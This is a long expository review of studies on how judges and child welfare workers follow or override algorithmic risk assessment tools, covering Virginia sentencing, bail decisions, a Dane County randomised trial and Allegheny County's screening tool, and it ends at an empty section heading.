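In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges diverted 44% of the defendants for whom the tool recommended diversion and 16% of those who scored above the cutoff. The difference between these rates overstates the tool's influence, because low-risk defendants usually had shorter criminal records and judges would have diverted more of them even without the tool.

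Comparing defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it gives a better measure. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% longer. This jump was largest in the tool's first two years. In most later years it was too small to distinguish from zero, so judges in Virginia, like those in Kentucky, seem to have drifted back towards their old habits.

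Garrett and Monahan found that judges diverted 42% of low-risk defendants in 2016. The rate for individual judges ranged from 7% to 85%. Some of that spread must be chance, since there were only about 21 low-risk defendants per judge that year, but the rates for whole judicial circuits also ranged from 22% to 67%. Nearly half of the diverted low-risk defendants were still incarcerated, in a local jail instead of a state prison.

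### Why imprisonment and reoffending didn't fall

Judges diverted 34% of eligible defendants before the tool was introduced and 33% afterward, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The share who went to prison or jail rose from 81% to 82%. To account for wider changes in sentencing, the later paper compared eligible defendants with defendants the tool didn't cover, and also found no net effect.

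Stevenson and Doleac (2023, *Online Appendix*) estimate that full compliance would have greatly reduced confinement. If every low-risk defendant had avoided confinement, the share of eligible defendants in prison or jail would have fallen by 19 percentage points. If those facing prison had instead received a year in jail, the share would have fallen by 7 points.

Incomplete compliance could explain a small reduction, but not the lack of any reduction. There seems to have been none because judges also reacted when the box was empty. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest, although the commission had designed the tool only to make sentences lighter.

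Something similar happened with a separate tool for sex offenders, which Virginia introduced in July 2001. It could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, by 50% or more for defendants with high scores. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime. Several judges told them this, and the explanation resembles Albright's account of Kentucky. The sentencing data can't confirm it, however.

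Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk defendants should have reduced crime even if total prison time stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Their main estimate is that the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point.

Defendants just above the cutoff served more time and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it. This suggests that prison did not make high-risk defendants more likely to offend after their release.

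A more plausible explanation is that judges learned little from the tool. When one defendant reoffended and another didn't, the one who reoffended had the higher score only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data, and it reached only 59%. Such scores are usually more accurate when they cover a wider range of offenders, because it is easier to rank a 70-year-old leaving prison and a teenager by risk than to rank people with similar records.

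### Leniency towards the young

Judges also had aims that conflicted with sentencing by risk. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so being young counted heavily against defendants on the checklist. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they see young people as more impulsive and less to blame, and expect many to grow out of crime.

Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. This was true even among defendants the tool rated high risk, though judges diverted only 16% of that group overall. Among defendants who also had the same judge, Stevenson and Doleac found that the younger ones received sentences about 23% shorter.

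The tool still put more young people in prison or jail, raising their chance of confinement by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had fully complied, it would have risen by 15 points, so their overrides prevented most of the increase. The result doesn't depend on the age cutoff used to define youth. For defendants under 30, the actual rise was 3.5 points, and the simulated rise under full compliance was 9.4.

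A judge who overrides the score for this reason may accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong response. More training or a more accurate score wouldn't change her decision, since she isn't making a mistake about risk. Researchers who assume that judges care only about preventing crime may therefore count deliberate leniency as error and expect too much from a tool meant to correct it.

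Judges might instead have known things about young defendants that the checklist left out. Stevenson and Doleac built a more detailed risk model and found no sign that judges' departures from the tool followed it. The model used only recorded facts, so this test couldn't detect what a judge learned in the courtroom. But judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people, which fits mercy better than hidden information about risk.

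### Black and white defendants

The checklist didn't include race, but Black defendants had higher scores. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores.

Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial gaps in sentencing across the state. One likely reason is that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

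Judges' overrides differed by race as well as by age. When the tool rated defendants high risk, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones with similar scores and recommended sentences. There was no clear difference among low-risk defendants. The appendix reports that Black defendants' sentences were about 27% longer than those of other defendants with the same score. The difference shrank to 15% among defendants who also had the same recommended sentence, and to 12% among those who also appeared before the same judge. Some of the remaining difference could reflect facts about the cases that the records leave out.

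Racial gaps did widen among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff. Their sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants' chance of confinement also rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', though that estimate is less certain. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores. These judges may have differed from their colleagues in other ways, and each judge had few cases, so it is hard to tell who relied on the tool.

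It isn't clear whether full compliance would have been better or worse for Black defendants. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, it raises their relative chance of confinement by as much as 3 points or lowers it by as much as 2, depending on what sentence a diverted defendant gets. The more the sentences for low and high scores differ, the more a racial gap in the scores matters.

### What judges said about the tool

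Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. About eight in ten said they were familiar with the tool, and a similar share thought the risk of reoffending should affect sentences for drug and property crimes. Only about half always or almost always considered the tool's results, and around a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge paid the worksheets little attention and compared using them to going to psychics.

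New judges' training in the tool consisted of two slides in a 26-slide presentation. But lack of training doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to following its advice. Seven in ten judges rated the local alternatives to prison, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said they would sentence differently if there were more of them. One judge wrote that getting a first mental health appointment locally took thirteen weeks.

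Sentencing records support what they said. Judges gave more sentences without jail in districts that had more treatment for addiction and mental illness. This is only a correlation, and such districts may differ in other ways. But a judge who agrees with the prediction and the aim of diversion can still override the recommendation because there is nowhere suitable to send the defendant. If treatment is scarcer where one group lives, that group will benefit less from the tool even if every judge uses it in the same way.

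Six in ten judges thought they and their colleagues would divert more people if they had to give written reasons for refusing. But two-thirds opposed such a rule, often because of the paperwork. Kentucky's experience suggests the rule might achieve little, since judges there could satisfy a similar requirement with a phrase such as "flight risk".

### Recommendations that can't widen a gap

Designers can't observe how people follow a tool until it is in use, and by then it may have done harm. Ge and colleagues therefore proved a theorem that identifies exactly which recommendations are compliance-robust, meaning that they can't widen the gap left by unaided decisions, however people follow them.

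As before, U(x, a) and R(x, a) are a person's chances of a benefit under unaided decisions and under the tool's recommendation. Unaided decisions favour group B over group A. Ū(a) and R̄(a) are the averages of these probabilities among the members of group a who truly qualify. The recommendations are compliance-robust if, and only if, they meet three conditions:

1. R(x, A) ≥ U(x, A) for every x
2. R(x, B) ≤ U(x, B) for every x
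3. |R̄(B) − R̄(A)| ≤ |Ū(B) − Ū(A)|

The tool must never recommend less for anyone in the disadvantaged group, or more for anyone in the advantaged group, than they would receive without it. The gap between the groups in its recommendations must also be no larger than the gap in unaided decisions.

These conditions are enough because a person's final chance of the benefit always lies between U and R. Under the first two conditions, following the tool can only raise A's average and lower B's, so B's lead can't grow. A might overtake B, but A's lead would be largest under full compliance, and the third condition keeps that lead no larger than the original gap. The argument also works if people follow the tool at random or compromise between its advice and their own view.

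Each condition is also necessary. If the tool recommended less for some members of A than they would otherwise get, a decision-maker could follow it only for them, which would lower A's average and leave B's unchanged. Similarly, if it recommended more for some members of B, following it only for them would raise B's average and leave A's unchanged. And if the gap between the groups were larger in the recommendations than in unaided decisions, following every recommendation would widen the gap.

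In the earlier example, unaided teachers help 50% of the struggling students in group B and 30% of those in group A, a gap of 20 points. The table shows the largest gap that any pattern of compliance could produce from that starting point.

| Recommended for B | Recommended for A | Largest possible gap | Compliance-robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 30 points, B ahead | No |
| 50% | 50% | 20 points, B ahead | Yes |
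| 40% | 40% | 20 points, B ahead | Yes |
| 50% | 60% | 20 points, B ahead | Yes |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points, A ahead | No |

Recommending help for 60% of each group fails because teachers might follow the tool only for group B. Recommending 40% for each passes, but under full compliance group B would get less help than it does now, although all these students are struggling. The designer can avoid that by recommending 50% for both groups, or 50% for B and 60% for A. No robust option gives group B more help than it gets now, even though half of its students get none.

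The first two conditions apply to every kind of student, so they are stricter than conditions on group averages. Suppose teachers help 60% of B's struggling students who have good attendance and 40% of those with poor attendance, and the two kinds are equally common. A tool that recommends helping 50% of each kind leaves B's average unchanged if teachers follow it fully. But if they follow it only for students with poor attendance, B's average rises to 55%, and the gap grows from 20 to 25 points if A's average stays at 30%. A robust tool therefore can't correct teachers who overlook a particular kind of student in the favoured group.

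If unaided decisions are already equal between the groups, the only robust recommendations are those that repeat what people would have done anyway, so any useful advice would carry some risk of selective compliance.

### When a fair tool is the wrong choice

A tool can be compliance-robust and also improve accuracy if unaided decisions are too harsh on some members of A or too generous to some members of B. But Ge and colleagues prove that it may be impossible for a tool with both properties to also satisfy equality of opportunity in its own recommendations.

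Their proof uses an extreme case. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, 10% of A and 90% of B would repay a loan, and applicants within each group can't be told apart. A loan officer approves 5% of A and 90% of B. The error for each applicant is the squared difference between the chance of approval and the right answer, which is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who wouldn't.

- The officer's average error is 0.091, and the gap in approval is 85 points.
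- A tool that recommends approving 90% of B and 10% of A has an error of 0.090. It is compliance-robust, and its gap is 80 points.
- A tool with equality of opportunity must recommend the same rate for both groups. The best such rate is 50%, which has an error of 0.25.

An auditor who examined only the recommendations would reject the second tool because of its 80-point gap, even though it can't make the officer's decisions less equal. The same auditor would approve the third, which would make those decisions much less accurate. Ge and colleagues conclude that an accurate, compliance-robust tool may be a better choice even if its own recommendations are unequal.

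That conclusion holds only if the sole aim is to avoid making things worse. The second tool narrows the gap by at most 5 points, so someone who thinks an 80-point gap is unacceptable, whatever the repayment rates, would have no reason to be satisfied with the tool.

### A simulation with 170 judges

Ge and colleagues tested the idea on Virginia's sentencing records from 2000 to 2004. The benefit was a reduced sentence, and defendants counted as qualified if they didn't reoffend within three years of release. They used 15,106 cases from before the tool was introduced to estimate when each judge would reduce a sentence unaided, and later cases to estimate when each judge followed the tool's advice. They then simulated what 170 judges would have done with different tools in 2003 and 2004.

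| Tool | Effect on racial fairness | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's actual tool | Worse for nearly every judge | Worse for nearly every judge |
| Most accurate tool | Worse for 54% of judges | Much better overall |
| Most accurate tool with equality of opportunity | Better on average, worse for 14% of judges | Better on average, worse for 27% of judges |
| Most accurate compliance-robust tool | Negligibly worse for 2 judges | Better for almost every judge |

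The tool designed for equality of opportunity would have been fair if judges had always followed it. But under their estimated pattern of compliance, about 24 of the 170 judges would have made less equal decisions than they did without it. The judges whose fairness worsened most tended to follow the tool more often for white defendants when its recommendation was more lenient than their own decision would have been. The compliance-robust tool was designed to prevent such declines in fairness, and Ge and colleagues attribute the two small exceptions to estimation error.

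The simulation's result for Virginia's actual tool is less certain. It shows fairness worsening for nearly every judge, whereas Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial gaps statewide. The two studies measured different things, since the simulation covers only defendants who didn't reoffend and measures only reduced sentences. The simulation also has no comparison group of defendants whom the tool didn't cover, so its result could reflect other changes in sentencing rather than effects of the tool.

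### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires a good estimate of what people would decide unaided. Ge and colleagues show that if the estimate is off by at most ε for every kind of person, the gap can grow by up to 4ε. An error of 2 percentage points could add 8 points to the gap, and an error of 5 points could add 20, as much as the original gap in the teachers' example. These are worst cases, but the Virginia data include only about 73 earlier cases per judge, so the model has to estimate much of each judge's behaviour from that of colleagues.

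The simulation is a weak test of this assumption because the researchers used the same estimates of judges' unaided decisions to design the robust tool and to measure whether it improved on those decisions. If the estimates were wrong, the tool could look safe in the simulation and still widen the gap in court.

The theorem also assumes that final decisions lie between the unaided decision and the recommendation. This may not hold for Virginia's sex offender tool, which could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell. Green and Chen's experiments also suggest that seeing a prediction can change how much weight people give to risk in general. If a tool changes how judges think about cases where they don't follow it, the three conditions are no longer enough.

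The simulation also assumes that judges would comply with a new tool exactly as they did with the old one. This seems unlikely, because a judge might ignore a tool that often disagreed with her or trust one that was more accurate. The 14% and 54% figures depend on this assumption and could be quite different in practice. The guarantee holds for every pattern of compliance, but it only rules out a wider gap, so nothing would improve if judges ignored the robust tool.

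A more practical obstacle is that the recommendations may have to differ by race. The first condition sets a minimum for one group and the second a maximum for the other, so two defendants with identical records could get different recommendations because one is Black and the other white. American law allows a government to use race only under narrow conditions, as civil rights lawyers pointed out about Wisconsin's dropout scores, and a court might well forbid it in sentencing. Ge and colleagues also designed a separate robust tool for each judge, so the recommendation would depend on which judge heard the case. Both features would be hard to justify to a defendant who wasn't recommended for a reduced sentence.

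A tool that ignores race can still be compliance-robust in some cases. It must make the same recommendation R(x) for both groups, so the first two conditions become

U(x, A) ≤ R(x) ≤ U(x, B) for every x

In the teachers' example, any recommendation from 30% to 50% would work. But if unaided decisions favour group A for even one kind of person, no value of R(x) can satisfy both sides, so no tool that ignores group membership is robust. For example, no such tool would be robust if judges were harsher on Black defendants overall but more lenient towards Black defendants with no earlier convictions.

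The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on who qualifies for a reduced sentence. In the simulation, the only criterion is whether a defendant will reoffend, but many Virginia judges evidently thought that youth counted too. If a designer applied the same conditions to age, and judges' leniency toward the young included those who wouldn't reoffend, the young would be the advantaged group. The tool could then never recommend more leniency for them than judges already showed, and it could recommend less.

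## How well bail judges override risk assessments

Virginia's judges had legitimate reasons to override a prediction, such as mercy for the young, so an override there was not necessarily a mistake. Overrides are easier to evaluate in bail cases, because in some places the law lets a judge consider only whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial. In one American city with such a law, researchers estimate that about 90% of judges made worse decisions by overriding a risk tool than they would have by following it, while about 10% made better ones. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers withheld a risk score from judges in a random half of cases. Seeing the score moved judges' decisions slightly towards its recommendations but didn't make them measurably more accurate.

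### Outcomes that nobody observes

As in Kentucky, nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so researchers can't directly check whether the detention was a mistake. They call this the *selective labels problem*.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode a risk assessment tool. The judges detained 3,784 people whom the tool had recommended releasing. Nobody can check whether those overrides were right, because nobody can observe what the detained people would have done if released. The judges also released 3,142 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. Of these, 29% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with 14% of the people released on the tool's advice. The higher rate doesn't prove that the releases were mistakes, since a judge may think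 that a 29% risk doesn't justify jail.

To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Misconduct here means missing court or a new arrest:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among the people the judge releases − misconduct rate if the tool had chosen the same number of people

A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants by risk in the same order scores zero. A positive score means the judge's choices were worse than the tool's.

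The second term still depends on people whom judges detained. Angelova and colleagues estimate it using the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random to hearings within the same shift and period, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

Suppose the tool would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Judge A releases 80% of this low-scoring group, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. Judge B releases 90% of the group, and 11% of those released do. If the trend continues, releasing the whole group, as the tool would, would lead to a misconduct rate of 12%. Judge C releases 80% of all defendants, the same share as the tool, but chooses different people, and 15% of them commit misconduct. Judge C's overrides therefore raise the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

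The calculation would fail if the court sent safer defendants to judge B, because the difference between A and B would then reflect their cases as well as their leniency. It also relies on extending a trend beyond what some judges actually did. But without random assignment, researchers could learn almost nothing from the data. Using only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, Angelova and colleagues found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges might have done worse than the tool.

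### Most judges did worse than the tool

The study covers 37,855 hearings before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool was a simple points system based on age, criminal record and current charges. It gave one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest arrest score. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that also contained facts the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and notes by a pretrial officer.

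Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Some overrides may have been unintended, because the study counts a defendant who didn't pay bail as detained.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents a year. They also estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This estimate ranged from 74% to 98% when they changed the method, the definition of misconduct or the group of defendants. When they compared judges with a more complex machine learning model, 95% did worse than the model.

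Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. They also estimate that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone, compared with 15.9% of the people whom judges actually released. If both figures are right, the people whom judges detained would have been less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

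This result is much less certain than the comparison with the tool. The 14.7% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the true figure could be higher than 15.9%. The share of judges who did worse than chance falls to 41% without adjusting for when the hearings took place. It falls to 20% if misconduct means only missing court, and rises to 92% if it means only new violent offences.

When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. This weighting allows for the possibility that judges might have had other aims despite the law, such as preventing serious crime more than missed court dates.

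### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges weren't just luck. For each extra point by which the first half of a judge's cases predicted that the judge's misconduct rate would exceed the tool's, the gap in the second half was 0.69 points larger on average.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to compare good and bad overriding. They defined the "high-skill" group loosely, including every judge with less than a 90% estimated chance of doing worse than the tool. These judges heard about a fifth of the cases. On average, their defendants' misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

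Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded histories, so a court that monitored only compliance rates could not have told them apart. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that was one of several traits tested, and the result is no longer statistically significant when most of them are analyzed together.

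The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts outside the tool. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's usual decisions from the facts the tool recorded. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so their departures from it probably drew on relevant information, while the other judges did worse than the model of theirs. Angelova and colleagues could therefore estimate whether information outside the tool improved decisions, whereas the researchers at Georgia State University could only suggest that advisers used information beyond the records.

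Some of the less skilled judges' errors are visible in the reports. An out-of-state address lowered a defendant's chance of release by 9 percentage points with these judges and by 3 with the high-skill judges, although it was only weakly related to risk. The less skilled judges were also relatively more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

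Less skilled judges also reacted more to unrelated events. After hearing the case of a defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed, though the difference between the two groups is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Misconduct rates didn't detectably fall, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

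The high-skill judges may have done better partly because of the release conditions they set, not only because they predicted misconduct better. They were 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9 points more likely to require treatment for drugs or alcohol, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Treatment or supervision may have helped some of the people they released avoid misconduct. A tool that recommends only release or detention can't provide that help, and training judges to predict risk wouldn't teach them to provide it.

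In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, those in the high-skill group gave more weight to mental health, addiction and a defendant's finances, and less to race.

### White and non-white defendants

Angelova and colleagues also estimated how much more often each judge released white defendants than non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. This measure is close to separation because it compares people with the same true outcome. About two-thirds of judges had a wider gap than the tool would have had at the same release rate, and about a third a narrower gap.

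The estimates suggest that judges who are more accurate also treat racial groups more equally. In a 2022 draft of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang say that low-skill judges widened the racial gap, while high-skill judges generally narrowed it without closing it. Each additional point in a judge's racial gap went with a 16-point lower chance of being in the high-skill group.

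In Kentucky, much of the racial gap arose because judges in different places responded differently to the law. That can't explain these results, because the city's judges drew their cases from the same pool. Judges' reactions to violent crimes may be part of the explanation. After such a case, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

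Judges made poor overrides for white defendants too. For this group, 92% of judges did worse than the tool, compared with 80% for non-white defendants. Requiring every judge to follow the tool would probably have improved accuracy for both groups and narrowed the racial gap in most judges' decisions, but it would have widened the gap for the third of judges who were fairer than the tool.

### The Dane County trial

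All the city's judges had the tool, so the study can't show whether they would have decided better or worse without it. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Its officials wanted an evidence-based tool but were wary of "mixed – and sometimes inequitable" results, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

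The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey also use statewide. It scores a person's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, based on age and criminal record but not race or sex. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a *signature bond*, a promise to return that requires no payment. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners, who act as judges at first hearings, may use the scores but don't have to follow the recommendation.

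Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so neither prosecutors nor judges could choose the cases in which the judge saw the scores.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,891 people from the first year. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people without a score and 705 of the 948 with one, about 75% of each group. The table breaks these counts down by race and sex.

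| People arrested | Number | Signature bond, judge without score | Signature bond, judge with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 79% | 92% |
| White women | 246 | 79% | 79% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 71% | 70% |
| White men | 757 | 76% | 73% |

The gap in favour of women grew from about 5 points to 12 in the raw figures, but the table includes just 400 women, and chance could easily explain a change of this size. Imai and colleagues also compared men and women who would have behaved the same way under each possible bail decision. They found signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards risky men, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

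In the same counts, the gap in favour of white people fell from about 4 points to 1, and Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences. By a simple calculation, the margin of error on that 3-point change is about 8 points, so these early data couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the whole trial. Showing judges the score changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge could see the score, compared with 58% when the judge couldn't. But showing the score had no significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. About 28% of people committed a new offence in the group with scores, compared with 27% in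 the group without.

### Agreement and influence

As in Kentucky, the compliance rate overstates the tool's influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same 1,891 cases from the trial and found that judges made the recommended decision in 75.5% of cases where they saw the recommendation and 69.9% of cases where they didn't. Showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points.

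| Recommendation | Same decision, judge without score | Same decision, judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

Judges gave signature bonds in most cases where the tool recommended cash bail, even when they had not seen its advice, so their lower agreement with these recommendations was not mainly resistance to the tool.

The trial can also show whether the changed decisions were better, which no compliance rate can. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But a random draw puts about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond in each group. If the judge correctly gives signature bonds to more of them in one group, then fewer of them must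 have received cash bail unnecessarily:

change in unnecessary cash bail = − change in correct signature bonds

In Imai and colleagues' data, when judges did not have the score, 52.4% of people received a signature bond and committed no new offence, and 22.4% received one and committed a new offence. When judges had the score, the figures were 53.1% and 21.3%. By this formula, unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points and mistaken signature bonds by 1.1, so errors fell by nearly 2 points in total. For missed court dates, the same calculation shows that errors rose by almost 1 point. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for people's characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors, either overall or by race or sex.

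An ordinary randomised comparison shows separately how a tool changes decisions and how it changes outcomes. In the 2025 *PNAS* version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that their method connects the two and so measures the quality of the decisions.

The method assumes that the score influenced people's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash. That may not be quite true, because the recommendations also covered supervision and the lawyers could see the score. Judges might also have applied what they learned from the scores to cases where they saw no score, which would have made the two groups look more alike.

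### Judges compared with the tool alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the tool would have performed without a judge. Because a judge decided every case in the trial, they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, given what is unknown about people who received cash bail. Even at its best, the tool would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than judges did. This difference was particularly large for non-white people, and the tool also made significantly more errors overall in predicting new crime and new violent crime for them. For white people and for women, the results for new crime and missed court dates were inconclusive.

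This seems to contradict the study of 62 judges, in which the tool usually did better than the judges. The two places used different tools, but the studies also compared tool and judge differently. Angelova and colleagues set the tool's cutoff to match each judge's leniency, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. The tool recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while judges required it for 25%.

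A harsh tool does badly on a measure that treats unnecessary cash bail and mistaken release as equally serious errors. On that measure, cash bail is right only for someone more likely than not to miss court or commit a new offence, and fewer than 30% of people in the trial did so. Someone who thinks a mistaken release is much worse than unnecessary cash bail might judge the tool less severely. For missed court dates, judges were clearly better than the tool only if unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release. For violent crime, they were better even if unnecessary cash bail counted only 0.35 times as much. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

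They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was harsher than the judges too, and more often required cash when it was unnecessary, in every group by race and sex. Llama 3 is old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers didn't train it on the county's past cases, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer or specially trained model would do.

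Showing judges the score only in some cases would not have helped much either. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to show it. Under the rule they found, judges would see the score only for people with several high risk scores. They estimate that this would have reduced errors in predicting new crime by about 1 percentage point.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the score made so little difference. It didn't separate people well by risk, since those with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Requiring cash bail also seems to have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would do the same either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis counts it as correct to require cash from someone who would have offended regardless,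 even though this doesn't prevent the offence. If the 5% estimate is right, even a judge who knew exactly when to override the tool could have prevented little misconduct by choosing between a signature bond and cash.

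## Allegheny County: child welfare workers who departed from the score

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have used their discretion better than most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who made worse decisions than the risk tool they overrode. When a fault produced wrong scores, the workers' decisions stayed closer to the correct scores than to the wrong ones. They also investigated Black and white children at more equal rates than if the tool alone had decided. In a randomised trial in Colorado, hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell when workers could see a similar score, although the workers didn't investigate more of the families with high scores.

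### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people. About 13.5% of them are Black, but half of the reports to the county's child welfare office involve a Black child. State law requires the office to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, which mostly concern neglect.

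Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding whether to investigate an allegation. A call worker takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. The worker then runs the tool and passes everything to a supervisor, who decides. The investigators who visit families don't see the score.

The score runs from 1 to 20. The first version of the tool, used until November 2018, had two models. One predicted the chance of a new report within two years, and the other predicted the chance that the county would place the child in foster care in that time. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. Later versions predict only placement in foster care. The models use records of earlier contact with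 child welfare, courts, jail and other county services, but not race.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe two defaults:

- If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate. Only a supervisor can override it.
- If the score is 12 or less and no child is younger than 7, the tool recommends not investigating. Workers can override this without a supervisor's approval. The county added this default in 2018 and widened it to these limits in October 2019.

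In both cases the screen shows a notice instead of the number. For all other families, it shows the number and staff decide for themselves.

Supervisors often override the first default. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors declined to investigate 21% of the children that default covered. The true share is probably higher, because the overall investigation rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the county later corrected the data. An earlier study put the share at 34%.

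### Scores that a fault had miscalculated

The earlier study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), relied on a fault in the tool. During the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zeros for facts about a family's history, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

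Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different families. Among those whose correct score called for an investigation by default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers were good at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have been marked for investigation by default about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

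Staff caught fewer of the scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly put under the default, compared with 66% of all cases it put there. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates.

The investigators' findings suggest that staff had good reasons for their overrides. In the 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into, but for only 15% of the others. They hadn't seen the scores, so the scores can't have influenced them directly.

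Staff don't seem to have discovered the fault itself. The correct records were still in the county's database, and a worker who read them and barely glanced at the score would have made the same decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to these records helped, along with years of deciding without a tool. Workers hired since then may rely on the score more.

The Greek teachers also had the correct information, but when a suggested mark was wrong, they corrected only about half of the error. One possible reason for the difference is that call workers form a view before they see the score, whereas the teachers saw the suggested mark first.

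### The gap in investigations

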